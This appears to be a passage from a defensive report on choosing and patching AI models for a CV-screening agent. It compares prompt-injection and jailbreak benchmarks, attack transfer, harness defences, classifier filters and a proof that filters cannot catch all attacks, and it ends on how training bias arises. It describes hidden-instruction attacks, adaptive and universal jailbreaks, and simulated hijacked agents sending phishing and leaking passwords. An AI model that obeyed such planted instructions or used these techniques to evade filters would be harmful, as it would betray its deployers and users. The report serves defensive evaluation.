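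The differences between models were large. Grok 4 scored 0.20 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.59, for example. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure. Letting a model reason before answering generally helped, except in the smallest models. Model size made little difference. More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th for security.

Haiku 4.5 also came first at each of the three levels, and the best and worst models stayed much the same between L1 and L2. Bazinska and colleagues conclude that the type of defence should not affect the choice of model. This conclusion holds better at the ends of the ranking than in the middle, as the reversal in Reflection's data shows. L3 is also weak evidence for it, because changing the model changes the judge too, so the models were not tested in the same harness. The ranking did change with the kind of task the attack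 targeted. The employer could use b3 to choose which models to test, but to choose between them it would need its own snapshots, made from the contexts in which its agent went wrong.

The closed models ran with their providers' filters and the open-weight models ran without any, so a closed model's better score may come from the filters rather than its weights. Even without filters, the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking scored 0.34, which was better than GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off.

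### Attacks that transfer in one direction

In b3 every model faces the same attacks, but in a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, people attacked each model directly and could keep adjusting their attacks until one worked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of them succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final answer to the user.

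Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants knew the exact action they had to cause and could see the conversation so far, which real attackers usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The rates also depend on who attacked which model, because a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes, though the organisers hid the models' names and most models had a similar number of attackers.

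Most models were weakest at tool use, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 did worse when operating a computer through screenshots. Gemini failed in 16.2% of attempts when operating a computer and 8.9% when calling tools, while Opus failed in 1.1% and 0.6%. A company should therefore look at results for the kind of agent it runs.

After the competition, the team reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. This is closer to a swap test because every model faced the same attacks. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B. They succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition.

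Whether an attack carried over depended mainly on which model it had first beaten:

| Attacks that had beaten | Success against other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (the most robust) | 44% to 81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (one of the weakest) | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat robust models often beat weak ones, but the reverse is rare. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, draws the same conclusion. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to get past strong safety training, an attack has to exploit something basic about how models follow instructions, while simpler attacks work on weaker models. The top row covers only 44 attacks, so its percentages are rough. Participants could also reuse attacks that had worked on other models, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

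If the current model is weak, replacing it with a robust one should stop most of the attacks that now succeed. If the current model is already among the most robust, the attacks that succeed against it will probably succeed against its replacement too, and a weaker replacement will also be vulnerable to many simpler ones. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, so swapping one of those nine for another would give little protection against it.

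The one-way pattern can also mislead a team that tests a new model on its old model's failures. Those attacks were selected because they worked on the old model, so the test favors the new one. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5, yet participants who attacked Opus 4.5 directly found successful attacks in 13 of 37 scenarios. The employer should therefore write its 200 test CVs without looking at either model's results, or write an equal number against each model, rather than reuse the 200 that fooled model 1. A failure on the old attacks is still informative, since a replacement that fails on attacks collected from a weak model is probably weak itself.

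### Rankings from 2026

Upgrading to a newer model from the same provider can help a good deal against prompt injection or hardly at all. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results on Gray Swan's test from Anthropic's July report on Claude Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor Opus 4.8 and 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, almost the same as for its predecessor GPT-5.5.

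The success rate for one attempt doesn't determine the rate for 15. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to work, at least one of 15 would succeed in about 38% of cases, nearly twice the 20.0% that Anthropic measured. The likely reason is that the failures cluster, with some scenarios failing often and others almost never. An employer can't tell from the average which kind of scenario its own agent is in.

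Results from different testers can also conflict. OpenAI ran its own test of hidden instructions on the three GPT-5.6 models, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports:

| Model | Anthropic's figures, within 15 attempts | OpenAI's figures, average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
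| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

Sol is the safest of the three models in one column and the least safe in the other. The percentages measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable, but the order should be the same in both columns if security against hijacking were a single property of a model. OpenAI's three figures are less than a point apart, so their order may mean little. Both companies also have an interest in the outcome.

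Resistance to jailbreaks needs to be tested separately from resistance to hijacking. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was among the hardest models to jailbreak in the same month that, by Anthropic's figures, it was ten times as easy to hijack as Opus 5. Conley and Chang (2026) found in *Proprietary Problems* that the ranking for jailbreak resistance can also change between attacks in a single message and attacks over several. The employer's complaint concerns instructions inside CVs, so a ranking by jailbreak resistance is of little use to the employer.

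How an attack reaches an agent sometimes matters more than which model the agent uses. In a test called LivePI, five models from five developers followed planted instructions in all 15 trials when the instructions came through a group chat, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*. When the instructions came by email, the same models failed in 2% to 20% of 50 trials, as Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)* shows. Wizwand collects other people's results, and 15 trials is a small sample, but 15 failures out of 15 would be unlikely if the true failure rate were below about 80%. Switching among these five models would not have helped an agent that reads group chats, though it might have helped one that reads email a great deal.

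### CAISI's verdicts on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

A test result applies to the version tested. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

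The announcement is openly political and quotes the US Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But the results of Gray Swan's competition support its finding on hijacking, since participants broke DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario where they could test it.

Within a year, a newer Chinese open-weight model appeared harder to hijack. In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, after checking that its own copy ran properly. It used 31 public hijacking attacks, four malicious tasks and three routes into the agent (email, calendar entries and documents). For each combination of task and route, it picked the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and tested it on another. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to search repeatedly for better attacks, but only for one task and one route. GLM-5.2 withstood more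 rounds of that search than the other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused harmful requests depended on how they were worded. It refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a public jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits and had no malicious wording, it refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. A model can therefore be a good choice for an agent that keeps getting hijacked but a poor one for an agent that must refuse dangerous work.

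The report on GLM-5.2 includes no test of political narratives, so the 2025 finding gives no information about that model. An employer that cares about political slant would need to ask both models the same questions itself.

GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models come from different companies, so the difference between their results does not show that any one developer improved. Within the DeepSeek family, without the defensive policy, Reflection's fixed attack hijacked V4 Flash in 17.9% of runs and V4.1 Flash in none of 949. The employer should therefore repeat its crossed test when either model changes.

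### One defence around five models

The evidence so far suggests that the model matters a good deal, but *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the harness can matter too. SecureGARD is software that sits between the model and its tools. Whenever the model requests a tool call, SecureGARD works out what kind of action it is and which facts have to be true before it can go ahead. It then lets the call through ("ready"), blocks it ("forbidden"), or holds it until the agent has confirmed a missing fact ("waiting").

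In one example, a user asks an agent to send a payroll file to Dora. An email gives a false address for Dora and says somebody has already verified it. SecureGARD does not accept an email as proof, so it holds the call and lets the agent look Dora up in the contacts. The addresses don't match, so SecureGARD blocks the file from being sent.

Xiong and colleagues ran this defence with five models on AgentDojo, a public test with office, banking, chat and travel tasks. The defence stopped every attack on all five, but the share of tasks completed depended on the model. It ranged from 23.4% to 61.4% without attacks and from 28.0% to 69.8% with them.

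For two of the models there are also results without the defence:

| | No defence: hijacked | No defence: tasks completed | SecureGARD: hijacked | SecureGARD: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.3% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.8% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 61.4% |

Replacing an undefended GPT-4o-mini or adding the defence to it can remove most of the hijackings. Swapping the model lowers the hijacking rate by 24.5 points and raises the share of tasks completed by about 20 points. Adding the defence lowers the hijacking rate by 27.3 points but also lowers task completion by about 9 points. Doing both eliminates hijackings but leaves fewer tasks completed than with the undefended GPT-4o-mini. All completion figures are from runs without attacks. The loss was larger on a harder test with unfamiliar tools, where SecureGARD cut the share of tasks that Qwen3.8-Flash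 completed from 73.3% to 26.7%.

These results show that a strict enough harness can contain a weak model's failures, but they don't rule out the model as a cause. The harness also has drawbacks, and whether they are acceptable depends mostly on how much harm the remaining 2.8% would do.

No attack succeeded in the 477 attacked runs with GPT-4o-mini, but the true success rate could still be about 0.6%. In 26 of those runs, the agent took an action that served the attacker's aim, although it never completed that aim. The attacks were the benchmarks' standard ones, and Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted to a defence got past some defences with previously reported attack success rates of 0%.

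For the recruitment agent, SecureGARD has the same drawback as permission limits. It checks actions, but both complaints are about the ranking. The employer would have to rely more on the model, or on keeping suspicious text away from it.

### Reading the outcome

The table gives the usual meaning of each pattern in a crossed test. The percentages marked as invented come from the worked examples above.

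| Where the failure appears | Most likely explanation | Example | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one model, in every harness | The model, including any filters its provider attaches | 24% and 30% for model 1, 4% and 7% for model 2 (invented) | Test replacements with new attacks, and check that they still do the job |
| In all models, in every harness | A weakness the models share, a task that invites the failure, or a faulty grader | Five models hijacked in all 15 group-chat trials, in one harness (Wizwand) | Have a person check the grading, then restrict what the agent reads or does; don't expect a swap to help |
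| In one harness, with every model | The harness | 24% and 22% in harness A, 3% and 4% in harness B (invented) | Keep the model and remove parts of the harness until the failure stops |
| In one combination only | An interaction between model and harness | On one test, 17.0% for Muse Glimmer without the policy, but at most 0.5% for Muse Glimmer with it and for Kimi K3 either way (Reflection AI) | Change whichever is cheaper, then retest the exact combination that will go into use |

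## Testing whether prompts and filters stop the jailbreaks

Even if a failure occurs in every harness the model runs in, a patch may still contain it, as SecureGARD did, though with fewer tasks completed. Before paying for a new model, the employer should test whether patches work. It also needs a rule for deciding when they have failed, or it will keep adding a line to the system prompt after every breach.

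### Persistent susceptibility

An agent is persistently susceptible to jailbreaks if several independent patches have all failed. A patch fails if, once it is applied, either the attack success rate or the share of ordinary requests the agent wrongly refuses exceeds the limit set for the deployment. The refusal limit is needed because a patch can reduce successful attacks by making the agent refuse too many ordinary requests.

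Patches are independent if they work in different ways. Three rewordings of a system prompt count as one patch, because an attack that beats the first wording will often beat the others. Testers must determine *A* with held-out attacks and with adaptive attacks, which they revise after seeing how the patched agent responds.

The limit *a* depends on how much harm a successful attack does. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they need and how easy they are to find. The employer can use a simpler rule, such as counting an attack as successful only if it moves an applicant onto the shortlist.

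Without the limit *b*, an agent that refused everything would pass. To avoid this problem, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones, giving the refusal rate more weight. An average is convenient for ranking models, but a fall in successful attacks can hide a large rise in wrong refusals. Two separate limits are safer for judging a patch. The talk *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal* describes a similar rule for filter updates, in which a new version goes live only if it still catches attacks and its wrong blocks stay within a set limit.

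For the recruitment agent, a wrong refusal occurs when a filter holds back an honest applicant's CV. The test should include honest CVs that resemble attacks, such as one from a security engineer who defended AI systems against hidden instructions.

### The test in steps

1. Set both limits, and estimate how many tries attackers will get.
2. Collect attacks and divide them into one set for writing patches and several sets for testing. Keep all the attacks from one author, or from one family of near-copies, in the same set. Otherwise the team will test the patch on attacks it has in effect already seen.
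3. Write the patch using only the first set.
4. Run the patched agent on one of the test sets, several times for each attack, in the configuration that will go into use.
5. Give testers the patched agent and a fixed number of hours, and let them adapt. Record how often they succeed and how long the first success takes.
6. Run ordinary requests through the agent with and without the patch, and count the refusals that the patch adds.
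7. If the patch misses a limit, try a different kind of patch and use a fresh test set. Once the team knows which attacks got through, those attacks are no longer held out.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) took similar precautions when they compared classifiers at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They tested the classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks had never gone into the training data. Before comparing attack success, they also adjusted every classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, so that none could look more robust just by refusing more.

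Suppose the employer sets *a* at 5% and *b* at 1%. It tests each of three patches on 100 held-out attacks, 100 attempts by testers who adapt, and 1,000 ordinary CVs. These results are invented:

| Patch | Attacks used to write it | Held-out attacks | Adaptive attacks | Ordinary CVs held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | 2% | 11% | 31% | 0.2% |
| Input filter | 1% | 6% | 18% | 0.9% |
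| Limit on text length, with a much stricter filter | 0% | 1% | 4% | 6.5% |

All three patches look excellent on the attacks the team used to write them, but the system prompt fails on the other attacks. With only 100 held-out attacks, the input filter's 6% is too close to the limit to show whether the filter passes, but its 18% on adaptive attacks is clearly too high. The last patch appears to stop enough attacks, but it would hold back about 520 of the employer's 8,000 applicants a year. If at most one CV in a thousand contains a hidden instruction, as the study of real résumés suggests, it would stop at most about eight attacks a year. By the definition, the agent is persistently susceptible. Another model might be too, so the employer would have to run the same test on any replacement.

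### From one attempt to twenty

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For the lowest and highest rates in Gray Swan's hijacking competition, 20 attempts give:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 20 |
|---|---|
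| 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 8.5% | 83% |

To keep the chance of a breach in 20 attempts below 5%, the breach rate per attempt has to be below about 0.26%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 1,170 attempts without a breach.

Attempts are rarely independent, however. If failures cluster in a few scenarios, as GPT-5.6 Sol's seem to, the formula overstates the risk. For example, an agent that fails 85% of the time in a tenth of its scenarios and never in the rest has an average failure rate of 8.5%. For 20 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario, the formula gives an 83% chance of at least one failure, but the actual chance is about 10%.

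Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, so the twentieth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first. Resending one attack 20 times measures neither effect well.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how far real attempts can depart from the formula. It covers 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, of which 2.8% succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success, and the average participant made more than 1,200. But only 1,179 people, about a quarter, had any success. Many participants probably made only a few attempts, but differences in skill and choice of target must also have mattered. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super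 VL.

The employer's attackers are mostly different applicants who each try once, so it is more reasonable to assume that their attempts are independent, unless they copy the same text from the internet. If eight CVs a year contain jailbreaks, a hypothetical failure rate of 24% gives an 89% chance of wrongly promoting at least one of those applicants. Lowering the rate to 4% reduces that chance to 28%.

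### Grok 4 with and without a system prompt

A single patch can make an enormous difference. SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025) describes more than 1,000 attack scenarios that the company ran soon after xAI released the model in July 2025. SplxAI tested Grok 4 with no system prompt, with a short one for a finance chatbot, and with a "hardened" version that its own software had rewritten. It tested GPT-4o only without a prompt. Higher scores are better:

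| Model and prompt | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no system prompt | 33.78% | 18.04% | 0% |
| Grok 4, no system prompt | 0.30% | 0.42% | 0% |
| Grok 4, basic system prompt | 90.74% | 98.81% | 86.18% |
| Grok 4, hardened system prompt | 93.60% | 100% | 98.20% |

Business alignment means staying within the company's policies and the chatbot's intended subject. Both models scored zero without a prompt, since they had no information about the business.

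Grok 4's results without a system prompt were bad enough to reject it, but adding a few dozen lines of text removed most of its failures. Its good score on the b3 benchmark, where every agent has a system prompt, is consistent with this. The employer should therefore judge a model in the configuration it would actually use, rather than reject it for failing without a prompt.

SplxAI sells both this kind of testing and the software that hardened the prompt, and its figures come from one set of attacks. The software rewrites a prompt and retests it until the model resists those attacks, so the hardened prompt's scores don't show how well it would resist new ones. The basic prompt's scores are better evidence because SplxAI wrote that prompt before the hardening began. But SplxAI doesn't report how the prompts held up against testers who adapted to them, or how often the model wrongly refused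 requests. It also gives no results for GPT-4o with the same prompts, so the table doesn't show which model is safer once patched.

### A search over 48 settings

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) found much less benefit from prompts and filters. The study tested all 48 combinations of four optional safety instructions and three filter modes on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Each combination was tested on 50 jailbreak prompts, 50 requests for malicious code and 50 harmless prompts.

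Without any protection, 98% of the 50 jailbreak prompts succeeded. Adding both instructions against jailbreaks raised the figure to 100%, a difference of one prompt. Also adding a filter lowered it to 90%, and a third instruction, against malicious code, lowered it to 88%.

The measurement behind these numbers is doubtful, so they are not strong evidence against patching. One classifier served as both the filter and the grader. In "mild" mode, the filter substituted a standard refusal for any answer with a risk score of 0.5 or more. If the grader used the same cut-off, the filter would have replaced every answer the grader would have marked as harmful. Most of the 90% would then be refusals that the classifier marked as harmful because its input also included the attack prompt. The classifier also marked 42% of the unprotected model's answers to harmless prompts as harmful.

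The "strict" mode is misnamed, since it replaced only answers that scored 0.8 or higher and so blocked less than the mild mode. Yet with no safety instructions, requests for malicious code succeeded 38% of the time in strict mode and 44% in mild mode. A weaker filter can't be better at stopping attacks, so six-point differences in this study are probably due to chance or grading error.

The search method is more useful than the success rates. Abdulkadir also used Optuna, a program that chooses which settings to try next. In 24 short trials, it found settings about as good as the best of the 48, in roughly an eighth of the time. The employer could use the same method to adjust a filter's threshold, but would then need to test the chosen threshold on held-out attacks, because the best of 48 settings will have scored highest partly by luck.

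### Classifiers at large developers

Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shows what a well-funded filter can do. While the protected model writes, a probe runs a small calculation on its internal activity and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system combines the scores from the probe and the classifier, and blocks the answer if the result is too high. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses numbers the model has already computed.

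Cunningham and colleagues tested this system and three earlier ones by paying people to get answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost, oldest system = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
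|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the extra computing for the newest system at about 1%, down from 23.7% for its first public version, which also raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. The newest system's gain in robustness over the two classifiers in sequence is much less certain than this reduction in computing. At the two classifiers' rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between one and two high-risk vulnerabilities on average, so finding just one in the newest system could easily be luck.

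Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that made the newest system answer all eight questions in that much detail. But experts outside the programme broke the two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The 0.05% comes from running the system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic. The rate for a particular customer could be quite different. For example, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a laboratory would probably see more wrong refusals than a recruiter.

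Counting successful jailbreaks also doesn't measure how useful the answers are. Two kinds of attack that can evade classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. An attack that gets past the classifiers may therefore still leave the attacker with a much less capable model.

### What happened when Anthropic patched Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to patch Claude Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Three days after the model's release, the US government applied export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

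The 99% shows that Anthropic fixed the reported problem. It doesn't measure resistance to other attacks, because Anthropic built the classifier to stop that technique. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make a model fully robust to jailbreaks. It also says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so this bypass gave attackers little extra help.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks but also refuses more legitimate work. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. It later cut those blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported fewer wrong blocks than at Fable 5's launch but more than for Opus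 5. It also reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

A biologist who tested Fable 5 in June would have found it nearly useless and might have switched providers, but most of the blocks disappeared within two months. An employer that relies on a provider's filter should measure how often the filter wrongly refuses its requests, and measure again whenever the provider changes the filter.

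### Attackers who adapt

Tests with prepared attacks can make a system look much safer than it is. To compare four leading models, FAR.AI used software to combine known techniques into several hundred thousand attack prompts. It searched for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that $58 was enough to find one that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area tested, but that none worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI warns that skilled people could do better. For some models, expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

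The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body whose staff attack models before and after release, broke the safeguards of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic reported that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single messages to Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. OpenAI said that UK AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before launch, according to the security company Penligent. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

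*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found the same pattern with automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most of the attacks that still succeeded changed in response to the model's answers. Adapting an attack no longer requires a human expert at every step, because UK AISI introduced an automated technique in February 2026 that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

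The employer's applicants probably won't put in days of expert work to move up a shortlist. They also can't see the ranking, which makes it harder to learn from a failed attempt. The employer can therefore give its testers less time and less information than UK AISI has, as long as it records how much of each they had. A bank whose agent can move money should assume much more determined attackers.

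### What a filter can't guarantee

A filter is usually smaller and needs less compute than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no such prompt filter can catch every attack.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a coded message that is quick to write but takes a fixed amount of computing to read. Suppose a model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and will follow the instruction inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve it. Ball and colleagues show how to build the puzzle into a prompt that no filter that fast can tell from an innocent one. The filter therefore can't block the attacks without also blocking innocent prompts. The result assumes that such puzzles exist, a standard assumption in cryptography, and that innocent prompts are varied enough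 to hide them.

Checking the model's answers instead doesn't remove the problem. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, even ones with more computing time than the model. In their proof, a malicious model produces answers that are harmful by some standard but that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones.

Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but argue that weaknesses which seemed just as artificial have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. Still, the theorems show only that such models exist. They don't give a failure rate for any model on sale, and a deployment can tolerate some successful attacks as long as they stay below a limit. One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is compatible with the theorems and may be good enough.

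The theorem on prompts covers filters that lack full access to the model's weights and internal activity. Anthropic's probe uses that activity, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. Another way to avoid a weak filter is to have the model assess its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 do this after each reply. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the assessment comes after the reply, it helps find misuse but doesn't block the reply.

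When attacks are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can mean that most of the CVs a filter flags are honest. If the employer had a filter with these rates, it would catch about six of the eight CVs with hidden instructions each year and flag about 80 honest ones. A recruiter could check those 86 CVs by hand, but rejecting them automatically would be unfair to nearly all of those applicants.

Customers of a closed model can't install a probe because they can't access the model's internal activity. They can ask the same model to check each CV in a separate call, at extra cost, but an instruction hidden in the CV may work on that call too. The strongest filters therefore tend to come with the provider's model.

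### Investment or capability

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found little sign that more capable models are much harder to jailbreak, so the employer can't count on the next model to solve the problem. The report compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the differences in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). UK AISI concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort and money developers put into building and testing them.

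UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but some took far longer than others. Between two leading models released six months apart, the time needed for a successful attack on biological questions rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works on these tests, attributes the improvement to targeted work such as separate classifiers and extra training. On one model, jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Capability can't explain that gap, because both results came from the same model.

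This is good evidence that targeted work matters, but UK AISI doesn't report how much each developer spent, so its results don't show how much robustness a given investment buys. Hours of expert time are also a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges. FAR.AI reached a similar view from its own tests, reporting that the strongest safeguards came from more than a year of steady investment and that defences already exist for every weakness it found.

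A newer or larger model therefore does not reliably fix an agent that keeps failing. The employer should look for published results on instructions hidden in documents and ask providers what they have done about such attacks. It should then run the same test on the candidate model as on the old one, with the patches it would deploy.

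## How bias gets into a model during training

If a swap test shows that the agent's bias over applicants' names comes from the model, whether a different model is likely to have it too depends partly on how the first model acquired it. A rival's model may well share a bias learned from ordinary internet text, because most developers train on much of the same public text, but it may be free of one caused by the first provider's post-training.

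There is evidence that bias enters a model during both pretraining and post-training. Tests of the probabilities a model assigns to sentences point to pretraining, while tests of hiring decisions show large effects of post-training.

### Stereotype scores during training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured bias in more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Few developers publish checkpoints, so the study relies on open research models, mainly OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters) and Pythia (1 billion).

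The tests use paired sentences. In one pair, the first sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people and the second as full of diligent people. The model doesn't answer any question. The researchers calculate how probable each sentence is according to the model, and count how often the stereotyped one wins:

bias score = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[ log *P*(stereotyped) / length > log *P*(other) / length ]

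Here *N* is the number of pairs, and **1**[ ] is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Dividing by length removes the shorter sentence's automatic advantage. A score of 50% means the model favours neither kind of sentence overall. Of the two tests, CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs covering ten kinds of stereotype, and StereoSet has 2,106 pairs covering four.

These are the CrowS-Pairs scores for OLMo 2 1B. Mid-training is a shorter stage between pretraining and post-training.

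| Point in training | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 20.7% |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 34.2% |
| 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 43.2% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.4% | 43.2% |
| End of mid-training | 59.7% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| After post-training | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 44.1% |

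The overall bias score rose by 13.6 points during pretraining. Of those, 12 points came in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning to predict ordinary text. The other models also acquired most of their bias early.

Post-training left the overall score unchanged only because increases and decreases cancelled out. The race score fell by 3.7 points and the gender score rose by 3.4. A provider that reported only the overall score would miss both changes.

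The religion column shows that 50% is not a reliable baseline for no bias. A model with random weights can't have learned any stereotypes, yet it scored the stereotyped sentence higher in only 20.7% of the religion pairs. Something in the sentences, such as their wording, probably explains this. The change since the start of training is therefore more informative than the distance from 50%.

### Which words occur together

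Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model learns stereotypes in the same way as it learns the rest of language, from which words tend to occur near each other. To test this, they took samples of the models' training text and counted how often the word for a group appeared within 40 words of each description. They used a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [ *P*(*u*, *v*) / (*P*(*u*) *P*(*v*)) ]

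If "Italy" and "lazy" occur together as often as chance predicts, their PMI is 0. If they occur together twice as often, it is 1. For each pair of sentences, the researchers subtracted the PMI of the other description from the PMI of the stereotyped one. They then tested whether the model preferred the stereotype more strongly when this difference was larger, after adjusting for sentence length and word frequency.

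There was no such correlation before training. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was statistically significant on both tests in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. In OLMo, it stayed fairly stable through post-training.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody removed the associations from the text and trained the model again. Such a repair might be hard even for a developer that controls all the training text, because the effects of removing a source aren't easy to predict. When developers left Reddit out of one collection of training text, the gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, but the race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests.

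### Exchanging activations between versions

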